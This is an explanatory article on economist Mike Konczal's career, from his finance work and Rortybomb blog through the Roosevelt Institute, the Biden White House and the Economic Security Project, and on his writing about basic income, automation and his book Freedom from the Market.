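# Mike Konczal: career, writing and policy work

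## Education, jobs and government service

Mike Konczal is an American economics writer and policy researcher. He trained in mathematics, computer science and finance, worked as a financial engineer, and wrote the economics blog Rortybomb. He spent about fourteen years at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, and in 2024 went to work in the White House as an economic adviser to President Joe Biden. In February 2025 he joined the Economic Security Project (ESP), an advocacy organization that works on cash support for families, affordability and market power. He has written magazine and newspaper columns and a book, *Freedom from the Market* (2021), and has testified before Congress.

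Nearly all public information about Konczal's career comes from his employers, his publishers or Konczal himself. These sources are usually good enough for job titles but much less reliable for dates, and there is very little information about the early years.

### Illinois and finance

Konczal grew up in Chicago, according to his author biography at the Roosevelt Institute, and earned two degrees at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. *Mike Konczal*, a profile from the library group Oak Lawn Library Friends, lists them as a B.A. in math and computer science and an M.S. in finance. The podcast directory Podchaser lists the same degrees, but the two profiles share so much wording that they probably come from a single author's note, so Podchaser adds little confirmation. Neither profile gives the years he earned the degrees.

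The nearest thing to a date is a September 2025 post on the social network Bluesky, in which Konczal wrote that he was taking a graduate macroeconomics class on dynamic programming, a mathematical method for planning a chain of decisions when each one changes the options for the next. He wrote that he had last studied the material twenty years before, which would have been in about 2005, but he did not name the school or the course. Neither profile lists a doctorate, though his employer later called him a "macroeconomist" and he has used the title of chief economist.

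Before he moved into policy, Konczal was a financial engineer, someone who uses mathematics and programming to price assets and measure financial risk. Such work might include modeling what a bundle of mortgages is worth if interest rates rise, or how much a bank could lose if borrowers default together. The Roosevelt Institute's staff page, *Mike Konczal*, confirms that he held this job before joining the institute. Neither that page nor the Oak Lawn profile gives his employer, dates or duties. If he did finish studying around 2005, he most likely held the job in the second half of that decade, but this is a guess based on two vague statements.

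### From fellow to director at the Roosevelt Institute

The Roosevelt Institute, the nonprofit partner of Franklin Roosevelt's presidential library, took its present form in 1987, when two organizations honoring Eleanor and Franklin Roosevelt merged. In 2009 it expanded into policy research and started an economic policy blog, and Konczal joined soon afterwards. Its weekly newsletter, *Roosevelt Rundown* (2024), described him as one of the institute's earliest hires and credited him with 14 years of service by March 2024, which puts his start in about 2010.

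He began as a fellow. According to *Mike Konczal*, an early biography on the progressive news site Shadowproof, he blogged at New Deal 2.0, the institute's blog, and worked on financial reform, unemployment, inequality and access to financial services. By then he had written several papers for the institute on financial reform, and others on the deficit and the unemployment crisis. *Mike Konczal* in The Bond Buyer, a trade paper for the municipal bond market, lists much the same topics and adds "a progressive vision of the economy."

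He kept the title of fellow for years. Tantor's *Mike Konczal*, an audiobook publisher's biography, calls him a fellow and mentions his regular work for Vox, a news site launched in 2014. Some biographies that mention his 2021 book, including the Oak Lawn profile and *Mike Konczal* from the book's publisher, The New Press, call him "a director" without naming a department. So he was promoted after Vox launched, and probably by 2021 or soon after. It is unclear whether he ever held a title covering "progressive thought." The closest wording in the biographies is "progressive vision of the economy," which describes his research as a fellow.

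Konczal's last title at the institute is much more certain. The Roosevelt Institute (2024), in a press release of 22 March, called him its former director of macroeconomic analysis. Macroeconomics is the study of the economy as a whole, including employment, inflation, growth and interest rates. The institute's staff page lists full employment first among his team's subjects. Full employment means a labor market in which nearly everyone who wants work can find it. Some unemployment remains because some people are always between jobs, and economists disagree about how low the rate can go before prices start to rise faster. The team's other two aims, an economy that "truly works for everybody" and "the next generation of economic ideas," are too broad to show much about its daily work.

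Konczal wrote *Rewriting the Rules of the American Economy*, one of the institute's best-known publications from these years, with Joseph Stiglitz, the Nobel laureate who is the institute's chief economist. The launch took place on 12 May 2015. The institute's press release gives the correct year, but its newsletter from the same day dates the publication to 2013. The earlier date cannot be right, because the interview Konczal gave at the launch, The Nation's *Why Progressives Want to Rewrite the Rules—and the Story—of the US Economy*, describes Bill de Blasio appearing at the Capitol a few hours later as mayor of New York, and de Blasio did not take office until January 2014.

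### The National Economic Council

The National Economic Council (NEC) is the White House office that coordinates economic policy for the president. Most economic decisions involve several departments. A tax credit for factories, for example, concerns the Commerce, Energy and Labor departments as well as the Treasury. The NEC's staff bring together officials from these departments, set out the options and follow up after the president decides. The NEC is separate from the Council of Economic Advisers, which mainly does economic analysis. Lael Brainard, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, ran the NEC when Konczal joined.

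The White House announced on 22 March 2024 that Konczal would become special assistant to the president for economic policy. The web version of the Roosevelt Institute's newsletter, *Mike Konczal to Join the National Economic Council* (2024), is dated 25 March but still describes the announcement as made "today." The press release is dated 22 March, and the original newsletter was emailed that evening.

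In its announcement, the institute wrote only that Konczal "will be appointed." The White House (2024) listed "Konczal, Michael T." in its annual staff report to Congress as an employee on 1 July 2024, at a salary of $139,500. He therefore started during the roughly fourteen weeks between the announcement and that date.

The report also indicates his seniority. Assistants to the president, the top rank, earned $168,000 or $180,000, and deputy assistants earned $155,000. Konczal was in the third rank, special assistants, who generally earned $121,500 or $139,500, and he received the higher rate. Some special assistants had a field in their titles, such as labor policy or housing. Konczal's title was just "economic policy," as was that of his colleague Michael Negron. In *Examining Monetary Policy and Economic Opportunity*, his testimony to a House task force, Konczal (2025) told members that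 he had specialized in macroeconomic issues.

In that testimony he also gave himself a grander title, "Special Assistant to the President and Chief Economist for the National Economic Council." Neither the White House report nor the Roosevelt Institute's announcement includes "chief economist," and the title backed by an official document is special assistant to the president for economic policy. The staff report covers a single day, so he may have gained the longer title later in 2024, or the NEC may have used it internally without putting it on the payroll list. When he next described the job to Congress, in *Testimony of Mike Konczal* (Konczal, 2026) in May 2026, he left out "chief economist."

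Konczal did not say in either piece of testimony when he left the White House. Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025, and aides like him normally leave with their president. By 27 February, ESP was describing him as having "previously served" in the administration. If he stayed until the end of the term, he worked in the White House for at most ten months.

In the press release about Konczal's White House appointment, Felicia Wong, then the Roosevelt Institute's president, said the recovery after the COVID-19 pandemic came from "policies with Mike's fingerprints all over them." Stiglitz placed him "at the center" of the institute's efforts to explain how markets work. Wong was his boss and Stiglitz his co-author, and both had an interest in presenting the appointment as a success for the institute. Wong more or less said so when she called Konczal an example of the institute's belief that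 "personnel is policy." The statements are decent evidence that his colleagues valued him but weak evidence that he shaped the recovery, because neither Wong nor Stiglitz named a law or provision that came from his work.

### The Economic Security Project

On 27 February 2025, ESP announced in Playbook, Politico's morning newsletter, that it had hired two former Biden officials, Konczal as senior director of policy and research and Adriane Brown as senior communications director. Konczal wrote on Bluesky that he would be "helping direct their research and policy," and described the essentials as "fighting economic insecurity and corporate abuse, building social insurance and competitive markets." Social insurance means public programs, such as Social Security and unemployment insurance, that protect people against common risks. Five days after the announcement, he testified to the House task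 force under his new title.

The Economic Security Project, the organization he joined, had started with a narrower purpose. It was founded in 2016 by Natalie Foster, an organizer who had run digital work for the Sierra Club; Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook; and Dorian Warren, an academic turned organizer who was then a Roosevelt Institute fellow. It launched publicly on 8 December, a month after that year's presidential election, as Basic Income News reported at the time, although its executive director later recalled a launch "within days" of the election in the organization's *This movement — and our team — is growing* (2022). The founders pledged $10 million over two years for projects exploring a basic income. In a statement that more than 100 people signed, they argued that automation, globalization and the growing weight of finance were changing the nature of work, and that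 regular, unconditional cash might be the most effective way to give people security. Foster later said in Inside Philanthropy's *Who’s Helping Push the Idea of a Basic Income* that the founders also wanted to root the idea in its "social justice lineage."

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of income or work. A guaranteed income is also regular and unconditional, but it may go only to people below a certain income. Warren blurred the two at the launch by calling for "a guaranteed basic income for every man, woman, and child," which is a UBI. The Economic Security Project (ESP) went on to support mostly the more limited kind. Its *Timeline* includes the Magnolia Mother's Trust, which in December 2018 began paying $1,000 a month to 20 Black mothers in Jackson, Mississippi, and a pilot in Stockton, California, which began payments in February 2019.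 ESP uses the label "guaranteed income for kids" for the 2021 expansion of the Child Tax Credit, a federal tax benefit for families with children.

ESP also expanded well beyond cash. In 2019 Hughes called for the breakup of Facebook, and a $10 million Antimonopoly Fund followed. By 2022 ESP was running two campaigns, one for a guaranteed income and one against monopoly power. In 2024 it promoted Direct File, a free government service for filing federal taxes. The *Timeline* is an advocacy group's account of its own victories, so its claims to have "secured" policies should be treated with the same caution as Wong's compliments. Around October 2025, when Konczal and his colleague Becky Chao published ESP's *The Affordability Framework*, the organization grouped its work under four headings: affordability, cash tax credits, guaranteed income and "shaping markets." ESP makes grants, runs campaigns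 and produces research.

Konczal's taking the job is poor evidence that he favors a UBI, because the organization was not a single-issue basic income group and his own list of essentials did not mention basic income.

The Economic Security Project (ESP) already had ties to Konczal's former employer, the Roosevelt Institute, when he joined. The institute was among ESP's first six grant recipients in 2016, with money for research on universal basic income and cash transfers that included macroeconomic modeling. Wong, Konczal's former boss, joined ESP's board in October 2022 while she was still running the institute, and an ESP staff page online in January 2026 listed her as board treasurer.

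Some other websites continued to list his old job. In April 2026 his author page at The Nation still listed him as a director at the Roosevelt Institute. In June 2026 his page on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, still described him as leading the institute's macroeconomic team, more than two years after the institute had started calling him a former director. His Bluesky profile names his current employer but shortens his title to "Director of Policy and Research," which is Chao's title on the Economic Security Project's staff page. The same page lists Konczal as "Senior Director of Policy and Research." He gave the full title to a House subcommittee on 14 May 2026, and the project used it when it posted his testimony in its news section. That is the latest dated record of him in the post.

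## The Rortybomb blog and his journalism

Konczal attracted readers as a blogger before he worked in policy. He was writing Rortybomb by 2009, when banks were still failing and American unemployment was heading for 10 percent. The name seems to refer to the philosopher Richard Rorty, and Konczal kept it as his handle on his author page at The Nation. His reasons for starting the blog are unclear, but the crisis had grown out of mortgages, securities and badly measured risk, which a financial engineer could explain better than most political writers.

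In October 2010, Konczal wrote a series called "Foreclosure Fraud for Dummies." Several large mortgage companies had just halted foreclosures after admitting that employees had signed court papers without checking them. Konczal explained why the problem was more serious than sloppy office work. A home loan consists of a note, which is the borrower's promise to pay, and a mortgage, which gives the lender a claim on the house. When banks bundled loans into securities, they had to pass the documents correctly from one owner to the next. If they had failed, it might be unclear who had the right to take the house.

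Time magazine named Rortybomb, a one-man project, one of the 25 best economics and finance blogs, according to Konczal's early biography at Shadowproof. The political theorist Corey Robin called it "must reading" on economic and financial questions. Robin also described how one of Konczal's posts drew the blogger Matthew Yglesias back into an argument over how the government should create jobs. Yglesias thought the left should care more about monetary policy, meaning the Federal Reserve's control of interest rates and credit, and suspected that nostalgia for 1930s public works programs was getting in the way. Robin thought Yglesias had misdescribed both the debate and Robin's own view.

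Konczal probably got his fellowship at the Roosevelt Institute because of Rortybomb, since he had no doctorate and no known record in government, and the institute wanted people who could write for its new blog, New Deal 2.0. He kept writing Rortybomb during the fellowship, and his best-known post dates from that period.

### The "We Are the 99 Percent" analysis

In September 2011, Occupy Wall Street protesters set up camp in a New York park. A companion Tumblr blog, "We Are the 99 Percent," published photographs of people holding signs about their circumstances. Critics complained that the movement had no demands. In early October, Konczal tried to work out from the blog what its contributors wanted.

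Jill Walker Rettberg, a scholar of digital culture in Norway, explained on her blog jill/txt that Konczal wrote a script to pull all the text from the site, then picked out key words and the ages of the people posting. A tally like this shows which subjects come up most often across more pages than most people would read. Rettberg thought it a useful example for teaching students digital methods.

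Konczal found that people wrote about health care, education, bills, food, rent and debt. They were not asking for the cheap gas, cheaper credit or giant houses that some critics had assumed they wanted, nor for much of what the left usually wants. In passages quoted in *Straight Out of Antiquity* (Kwak, 2011), Konczal noted that they did not call for mass unionization, shorter working days or more pay, and wrote that very few even suggested that a job should mean something.

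Konczal then compared the Tumblr posts to the demands of ancient revolts. The anthropologist David Graeber had cited Moses Finley, a historian of the ancient world, for the idea that popular revolts in antiquity always had the same program, to cancel debts and redistribute land. Finley called it the slogan "of a peasantry, not of a working class." Konczal thought the posts fitted this pattern and called it "straight out of antiquity." Debt relief was the same demand, and he treated a bare minimum to live on as the equivalent of land.

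James Kwak, who helped run the economics blog Baseline Scenario, had also read a fair amount of the Tumblr and agreed that the hopes expressed there were modest. He found this depressing because it suggested that workers had fallen back to a time before the organized labor movement. His reading supports Konczal's somewhat, but both men drew on the same Tumblr, so their agreement can't show that its posts were typical of people who hadn't posted.

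The contributors probably weren't representative. They chose themselves, knew about the site, sympathized with the protest and were willing to show their troubles to strangers. The site's introduction also set a tone by mentioning people who had been called lazy and spoiled. A script that collects text would miss anything written only on a sign in a photograph. The analysis therefore can't show what the protesters in the park wanted, let alone what 99 percent of Americans wanted.

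Konczal's most interesting claim, about what people did not ask for, has a further problem. The entries that one of Kwak's readers copied out mostly list personal circumstances, such as an age, a student loan balance, a lost job or a lack of savings. Someone who wrote such a sign may also want a union, but the format gave them little reason to mention it. Even the frequent words are ambiguous, because a person who writes "student loans" might want the debt canceled, free college for the next generation or a better job. The tally is decent evidence of what was hurting the contributors but much weaker evidence of their politics.

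Rettberg raised two other doubts in passing. She noted that a commenter on Konczal's post claimed to have found different results. She also noted that protesters were planning an event in Bergen, even though Norway already had universal health care, free higher education and a solid safety net, much of what Konczal thought would solve the contributors' problems.

Konczal ended his Rortybomb post *Parsing the Data and Ideology of the We Are 99% Tumblr* with his own proposals. He listed four gaps in American policy: no universal health care, no free higher education, a bankruptcy code rewritten for the benefit of the rich, and no basic income guaranteed to each citizen. He wrote that the country had only "piecemeal, leaky versions" of these protections and that completing them should be the ultimate goal. This endorsement of a basic income came in October 2011, more than five years before ESP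 launched, and he based it on poverty and bad luck, not automation.

### Columns and essays

Konczal was soon writing for many outlets. The early Shadowproof biography lists The American Prospect, Slate, The Atlantic's business site, NPR's Planet Money, The Nation and Baseline Scenario. At the Roosevelt Institute he moved from New Deal 2.0 to its successor, Next New Deal. By May 2013 he also had a weekly column at Wonkblog, the Washington Post's policy blog. After Wonkblog's founder, Ezra Klein, left to start Vox, Konczal wrote for Vox too.

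He wrote longer, more theoretical pieces for small magazines. He was a contributing editor at Dissent, a quarterly of the democratic left, and wrote essays for The New Inquiry, an online magazine of criticism. One of his New Inquiry essays, from November 2013, discussed Philip Mirowski, a historian of economic thought. Finance needs a standardized product, such as a mortgage that resembles thousands of others, and "Buying the Future," published there in April 2014, examined what happens when people become the product.

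Konczal's main concerns are easiest to see in The Nation, where seven of the ten columns he published between July 2021 and October 2023 were about the recovery from the pandemic, jobs or inflation. In October 2021 he defended the American Rescue Plan, President Biden's $1.9 trillion relief law, arguing that two dire predictions by critics had both proved wrong and that a full-employment recovery was possible. In February 2023 he was willing to accept inflation a little above 2 percent for a short period if that preserved the gains in the economy. By October 2023 he was arguing that the growing number of people in work had helped bring inflation down. Central banks usually expect to fight inflation by cooling the job market, but more workers can also mean more goods and services, which takes some pressure off prices.

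Konczal also wrote about what governments can do for themselves. In April 2023 he highlighted direct pay, a feature of the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's climate and energy law. Tax credits are normally useless to a city or a public power company because neither owes federal income tax. Direct pay lets them collect the credit in cash, and Konczal saw this as a chance for the public sector to start building things again.

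He also wrote about monopoly. In The Nation in May 2016, he argued that the state had to step in as industries became more concentrated. He returned to the subject in December 2022 in a column about the ticket seller Ticketmaster. Taylor Swift's fans were furious with the company at the time, and Pearl Jam had tried and failed to beat it in 1994. He wrote these columns years before he joined ESP, so his interest in market power did not begin there.

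Konczal now also has a Substack newsletter, which he describes as "data-driven, theory-informed analysis of economics and public policy." It had just over 4,000 subscribers in September 2026, a modest number for a writer with his publication record, but his readership may always have been keen rather than large. The Roosevelt Institute quotes the New York Times Magazine as saying he has "a cult following among progressives."

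### Basic income

Konczal returned to basic income at Wonkblog on 11 May 2013, in "Thinking Utopian: How about a universal basic income?" He stressed the policy's benefits but took the left's objections seriously. The Basic Income Earth Network, which promotes discussion of basic income, noted that he showed how the idea attracts and repels people on both the left and the right.

UBI is unusual in that it can appeal to people on both the left and the right. A person on the left may like it because workers with some guaranteed money can turn down a bad job, and a person on the right may like it because cash comes with fewer rules and officials than most welfare programs. But the left-winger may suspect that the right-winger wants to pay for it by abolishing all other programs, and the right-winger may worry that people will stop working. Both can say they support UBI while wanting quite different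 policies.

The column drew several replies. Within two days, Joe Weisenthal had presented its idea in Business Insider as a way to stimulate the economy, and a Daily Kos writer had called for more utopian thinking, including about worker-owned businesses. Peter Frase, an editor at the socialist magazine Jacobin, also replied. Matt Bruenig, writing for the think tank Demos, called it "a wonderful piece" about a sadly neglected idea but objected to the word "utopian."

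Bruenig had a point, because Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. The payment is too small to live on, but it is universal, unconditional and run by an ordinary state government. Konczal's 2011 post also fits Bruenig's view better than the 2013 headline does, since it treated a basic income as completing something the United States already had, with gaps. Still, "utopian" was a fair description of the politics, as Congress was not close to passing a UBI in 2013.

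In August 2014 Konczal criticized the "pragmatic libertarian case" for a basic income, which Matt Zwolinski had made in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. Zwolinski, a libertarian philosopher at the University of San Diego, argued that a basic income would be better than the existing welfare state, which had at least 126 separate federal programs for the poor. He didn't claim that it would be part of an ideal libertarian society. He said cash would need fewer bureaucrats, give lobbyists less to fight over and stop the government from supervising how poor people live. His definition of a basic income included a negative income tax, in which the payment shrinks as a person's other income rises.

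Konczal replied at Next New Deal that the case was flawed because it mistakenly pictured the welfare state as a vast number of offices, each using up a share of the money. A handful of large programs account for most of the spending, and many of the rest of the 126 are tiny. Abolishing a hundred small programs might make the system tidier, but it would free up very little money.

The large programs also had little waste to recover. Konczal put their administrative costs at about five percent, so of every $100 the government spent on aid, about $95 reached people. Eliminating those costs entirely would raise that to $100, a gain of about 5.3 percent, which is far too little to pay for a new universal benefit. About one American in seven was officially poor at the time, so a budget that could give each poor person $7,000 would give everyone only about $1,000.

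The largest program that a basic income might replace is Medicaid, which pays for medical care for people with low incomes. Turning it into equal cash payments would leave a healthy recipient better off and someone with cancer much worse off. Keeping Medicaid would avoid this, but a large part of the money for the basic income would be lost.

I think this would be decisive if Zwolinski's case depended entirely on savings, and it doesn't.

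A negative income tax avoids the problem of spreading the money across everyone, because it sends little or nothing to the well-off. The five percent figure also covers only government spending, not the hours applicants lose to forms, interviews and proving eligibility. Konczal's figures seriously weaken the claim that a basic income could pay for itself through savings on bureaucracy, but they don't address the objection that it is paternalistic for officials to tell poor adults what to buy.

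In 2011 Konczal had wanted a basic income alongside universal health care and free college, while Zwolinski wanted one in place of existing programs. Someone can consistently support the first and reject the second, so the 2014 reply does not show that Konczal had turned against basic income.

### Robots, wages and AI

In his 2015 column for The Nation, *Why Are Liberals Resigned to Low Wages?*, Konczal scorned the idea that machines will take people's jobs. Many people support a basic income because they expect this to happen. Wages were still lower than before the Great Recession, after a generation of almost no growth. Konczal complained that liberals kept blaming either workers' lack of skills for high-tech jobs or the loss of jobs to robots and globalization. He called this attitude "liberal nihilism" and said these explanations left liberals powerless to fix the problem.

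He objected that if robots were replacing workers, the economy should show the gains, and it didn't. He presumably meant gains in productivity, since a firm that makes the same goods with fewer people produces more per hour of work. He also objected to the skills explanation, because many well-educated people had stagnant pay or had ended up in low-skill jobs too.

But his main complaint was political. Blaming technology is comforting, he argued, because it means that no one is responsible, least of all policymakers. He blamed three things that people control. The Federal Reserve had been too cautious and might raise interest rates before workers regained their bargaining power. Companies had reorganized to send money to executives and shareholders, and had pushed risk onto workers through contracting and franchising. Government had let the minimum wage lose value, made it harder to form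 unions, and written bankruptcy and intellectual property laws that favored the owners of capital.

The productivity argument works well against the claim that robots explain thirty-five years of weak wage growth. It works less well against narrower claims, because machines can badly hurt the prospects of one occupation or town without changing the national figures much. Konczal also gave no numbers in the column. He was explaining the past, and his argument doesn't rule out a later technology that does replace workers on a large scale.

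Konczal also suggested, in parentheses, that low pay was probably a reason many businesses didn't bother to upgrade their equipment. This reverses the usual story, because cheap labor slows the adoption of new technology. If he was right, the higher wages he wanted would give employers more reason to automate. That might be fine in an economy with plenty of other jobs, which would fit his emphasis on full employment, but he didn't discuss it.

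The column is slightly at odds with the origins of his present employer, ESP. When its founders launched it the following year, they cited automation as one reason to explore a basic income. Konczal had supported a basic income before they did, but his case did not rely on automation.

Since Konczal joined the Economic Security Project (ESP), it has said more about artificial intelligence. In July 2025, The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* examined the enthusiasm for universal basic income among AI executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI. Natalie Foster, ESP's president, spoke for the organization in the article. She described a guaranteed floor as a "trampoline" and said that the power of a few large technology companies needed its own policy response. ESP's paper *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* treats the number of workers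 AI will affect as uncertain and recommends both policy experiments and a stronger safety net. Both the paper and Foster's comments are consistent with Konczal's older writing on monopoly and social insurance, but they are not evidence of his own views on AI.

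## The book Freedom from the Market

In *Freedom From the Market*, Konczal (2021) argued that Americans have spent two centuries trying to keep parts of their lives out of the market, and that they saw this as a fight for freedom. The New Press published the 256-page book on 12 January 2021. Konczal was then the Roosevelt Institute's director of progressive thought, according to the notes for the Pitchfork Economics podcast episode *Winning Back Our Freedom from the Market with Mike Konczal*.

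The book grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. In the Dissent interview *Life Beyond Markets, with Mike Konczal*, Konczal told Tim Barker that he was then a financial engineer at Moody's KMV, which made risk software for financial institutions. Looking for critical writing on finance, he found Karl Polanyi, a political economist who argued in the 1940s that governments create markets deliberately and that people resist when markets take over too much of their lives. Konczal agreed but thought Polanyi gave little help with what to do next, since a clever libertarian could accept that the state builds markets and still want it to build free ones.

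### Freedom and market dependency

Americans often use "freedom" to mean that the government leaves them alone. Philosophers call this negative freedom and contrast it with positive freedom, the ability to do something, such as get an education. Konczal thinks the distinction doesn't hold in economic life because the government is always involved. He told Barker that he owns his house because he can keep other people out and the state will back him up.

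Konczal prefers an older idea from the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which people are unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over them. A worker who can't afford to quit is unfree in this sense even if the boss is kind, because the worker still depends on that kindness. Konczal calls the general condition "market dependency," in which people must rely on the market for things they can't do without. Someone who needs next week's wages can't hold out for a better job the way a shopper who dislikes the price of an apple can go elsewhere.

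In a review for the Catholic magazine Commonweal, the economist Matt Mazewski listed five reasons Konczal gives for limiting markets. Markets distribute even essential goods by ability to pay. They provide some things, such as health insurance, less efficiently than the state. They subject people to the will of others, especially at work. They don't reward unpaid work such as raising children. And they can't function without the state. The second reason is an ordinary argument about efficiency, and the last shows only that the rules of markets could be different, so Konczal's case that markets limit freedom rests mostly on the first and third.

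Konczal proposes two remedies in a passage that the blog Happening Here quotes in *A usable past for resisting market* (2021). The government should provide some services directly to everyone, including social insurance, education and health care, and elsewhere it should limit the market's reach, for example by capping working hours. In Bunk's excerpt, *Time Is the Universal Measure of Freedom*, he recounts how Boston carpenters, masons and stonecutters demanded a ten-hour day in 1835. They were willing to sell some of their time but denied that any man could dictate how much.

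Konczal does not want to abolish markets. He told Barker that he "would not necessarily say that this book is against markets," and that it was about their size and using them in the right places. His definition of capitalism as market dependency makes this somewhat less clear, because it makes an opponent of dependency sound like an opponent of capitalism. When Barker asked whether opposing one meant opposing the other, Konczal did not answer directly, saying that limiting dependency would let people "harness the positive aspects of markets."

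### Free land and wartime day care

The reformers in the chapter "Free Land" feared a life of wage labor. People without land had to work for someone who had property, and land cost money. Horace Greeley, the editor of the New-York Tribune, wanted the government to give farms away. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could have 160 acres if they built a dwelling and lived there for at least five years. According to Mazewski's review, 1.5 million people received 246 million acres in the following decades, almost the area of Texas and California combined.

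Konczal acknowledges that much of the land was free only because the United States had taken it by force from Native Americans. A separate Southern Homestead Act failed after the Civil War, which he blames on a failure to join civil rights to economic rights. He told Barker that he had debated for a long time whether to include the chapter.

Konczal calls the Homestead Act "an unapologetic demand to keep something away from the market." Majalla's *Market Value* replies that the law turned much of the continent into private property, and that homesteaders grew corn and wheat for sale from the start. This criticism is right. A homesteader escaped a boss but then depended on the price of wheat. Konczal's point holds only in that the government gave away an enormous amount of wealth instead of selling it to the highest bidder. He also told Barker that he included land partly to show that the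 state creates property, which is close to the review's position.

Wartime day care is a better fit. During World War II, many mothers who took factory jobs couldn't find or afford private care for their children. Funding for day care centers came from the Lanham Act, a 1940 infrastructure law. Konczal said in the Dissent interview that Congress rapidly passed a funding stream for day care, but according to Conversable Economist's *The National Childcare Program During World War II* (2024), the decision to spend the money on day care involved no public debate or legislation. At the program's peak in 1944, about 130,000 children were enrolled in 3,100 centers. Families paid a small fee and didn't have to prove that they were poor.

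Few if any centers took children under two, although working mothers wanted them to. After the war, women campaigned to save the program and won one more year nationally. California kept its centers permanently, but with a means test. In 1954 Congress created a tax deduction for childcare instead. Konczal dislikes the deduction because it helps only people who itemize their deductions and gives the most to the wealthiest people.

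Goldin, Olivetti and Ferrie (2025), in *Mobilizing the Manpower of Mothers*, found that the centers were eventually well funded for each child attending and generally gave good care. An earlier version of the paper, Goldin (2024), described the program as late to start, limited in scope and unable to raise women's employment much overall. New America's *The History of the United States' Nearly-Universal Child Care Program* is more positive and reports a rise in mothers' employment that lasted at least five years after the program ended. Both accounts could be true, since a program can change a great deal for the families it reaches while having little effect on national employment. The centers show that the government could provide decent care quickly, but they were much too small to show what care for every child would do.

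### Medicare and the Southern hospitals

Konczal's best example is about hospitals, and he retold it in *When Medicare Helped Kill Jim Crow*, an article in The Nation adapted from the book. In the early 1960s, Americans usually needed money or private insurance to get medical care. In the South, a Black patient with both could still be turned away. Selma Baptist Hospital in Alabama refused to admit any Black patients.

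Federal money had made this worse. The Hill-Burton Act of 1946 paid for new hospitals and required them to promise not to discriminate. But Southern Democrats added provisions that put hospitals beyond federal regulation and allowed segregated facilities if they were supposedly of equal quality. In Alabama, 65 of 67 counties used the money to build segregated hospitals.

Two laws then gave the government a way to force hospitals to desegregate. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination in any program that received federal funds and let federal agencies enforce the ban without waiting for lawsuits. Medicare, which President Lyndon Johnson signed into law on 30 July 1965, created public health insurance for people over 65. Hospitals needed federal certification to receive Medicare payments, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare decided to certify only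 those that had fully desegregated. It rejected the standard of "all deliberate speed" that the Supreme Court had set for schools, under which schools had desegregated very little in a decade.

With Medicare due to begin on 1 July 1966, both sides were taking a risk. A hospital that refused could lose a large source of income. If many refused, the Johnson administration would have to explain on the evening news why elderly people couldn't use their new insurance.

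The department did not seem eager at first. In December 1965 its secretary, John Gardner, missed a meeting with civil rights leaders. John Holloman, a Black doctor who chaired the Medical Committee for Human Rights, sent him an angry telegram that soon reached the press. A few weeks later Gardner began preparing his staff for the fight. Konczal admits that nobody can know whether Gardner would have acted without the embarrassment.

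Written promises had meant nothing under Hill-Burton, so this time the department sent inspectors. Car rental agencies working with local police gave them cars already reported stolen, which let the police arrest any inspector who pushed too hard. Black hospital workers risked their jobs to help the inspectors, in one case by drawing a map to the hidden break rooms for Black staff. Holloman's committee documented segregation with a 23-question form. One official recalled that 300 of the 500 documented cases he had seen came from the committee.

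In Lady Bird Johnson's home county in Texas, a hospital administrator refused to cooperate with Richard Smith, a Black doctor from the Surgeon General's office. Smith told him he had just thrown away $100 million in Medicare funding, a figure that seems far too high for one county hospital. Within a week, the board had fired the administrator and wanted to know how to comply.

In April 1966 only half of the country's hospitals met the requirements. By 21 July fewer than one in 200 lacked certification.

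*The Politics of Racial Disparities*, a case study of Jackson, Mississippi, supports Konczal's account of why hospitals desegregated. It found that hospitals there did so mainly because they stood to lose federal money. But it also found that many of the changes were cosmetic, so certification did not guarantee equal treatment.

As evidence on health, Konczal reports that about 40 of every 1,000 Black infants had been dying, and that the rate fell by nearly half within a decade. Many other things changed for poor families in those ten years, so hospital desegregation can't explain the whole decline. His figure for Mississippi, where infant mortality fell by 25 percent in the first year, is more persuasive because the timing is so close. Medicare didn't pay for the care of infants or other younger patients, but they benefited because hospitals had to desegregate for everyone in order to be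 paid for treating the elderly.

Konczal presents this as a victory over the market, and in one sense it was, because older people no longer needed to buy private insurance. But the hospitals desegregated to get Medicare's money. Hill-Burton, another large public program, had deepened segregation. Medicare had the opposite effect because its money came with a condition, a deadline and inspectors.

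### Reviews and replies

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2021) called *Freedom from the Market* "a great book" in a review of the same title, and disclosed that Konczal was a friend whose draft he had read. He thought the American examples were a deliberate political choice, because people who doubt that their country could run public day care have to face the fact that it once did. Mazewski, who disclosed no such connection, called it one of the best books he had read in several years.

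Farrell is right that a single case can refute the claim that something is impossible in America, but it can't show what the same thing would cost now or whether it would work without a world war. Konczal himself points out that even the kind of leverage the government had through Medicare has weakened. Under the Affordable Care Act, states that refused to expand Medicaid would have lost all their federal Medicaid money, but the Supreme Court removed that penalty.

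The historian Molly Michelmore, in *Freedom’s Just Another Word…*, liked the book but found its coverage of 200 years in under 200 pages a bit rushed. She also objected that New Deal and postwar liberals had often relied on private business, for instance by subsidizing employers' health insurance through the tax code. Konczal blames Republicans for that subsidy, which they secured in 1954. He conceded to Barker that the early New Deal programs had many "compromises and limitations," though he thought these sometimes hid how clearly the programs' advocates had talked about freedom.

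Stephen Eide, a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, was much less friendly in *America's Supposedly Socialist History*. He read the book as a case for socialism and complained that Konczal never makes clear how many goods he wants to take out of the market. Konczal says in the book that this depends on the technology and the part of life in question, and on the podcast he flatly denied being anti-market. His answers rule out the extreme reading but leave open what to do about housing.

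Eide also argued that Jim Crow was a poor example of a free market, because prejudiced people use any public or private power they can get. Konczal, in effect, rejects the idea of a neutral market that the government could stay out of. He told the podcast's hosts that the state always sets the rules and that the question is whose freedom those rules serve. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks markets would have ended segregation if left alone, but it also partly supports Eide's point, since the state had helped build the segregated hospitals.

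Eide's best objection is that public systems can end up serving the people who work in them. He cited teachers' unions that opposed reopening schools during the pandemic. Konczal told Barker that public programs are more open to democratic control than tax breaks. That is probably true, but a well-organized profession can still capture a democratic program.

### Cash or public services

Konczal prefers public services to cash for health care, education and childcare. Eide noted that the book criticizes economists, including progressive ones, for being too fond of universal basic income and vouchers. Konczal told Barker that when he began the project, people were arguing about whether to "just replace everything with cash."

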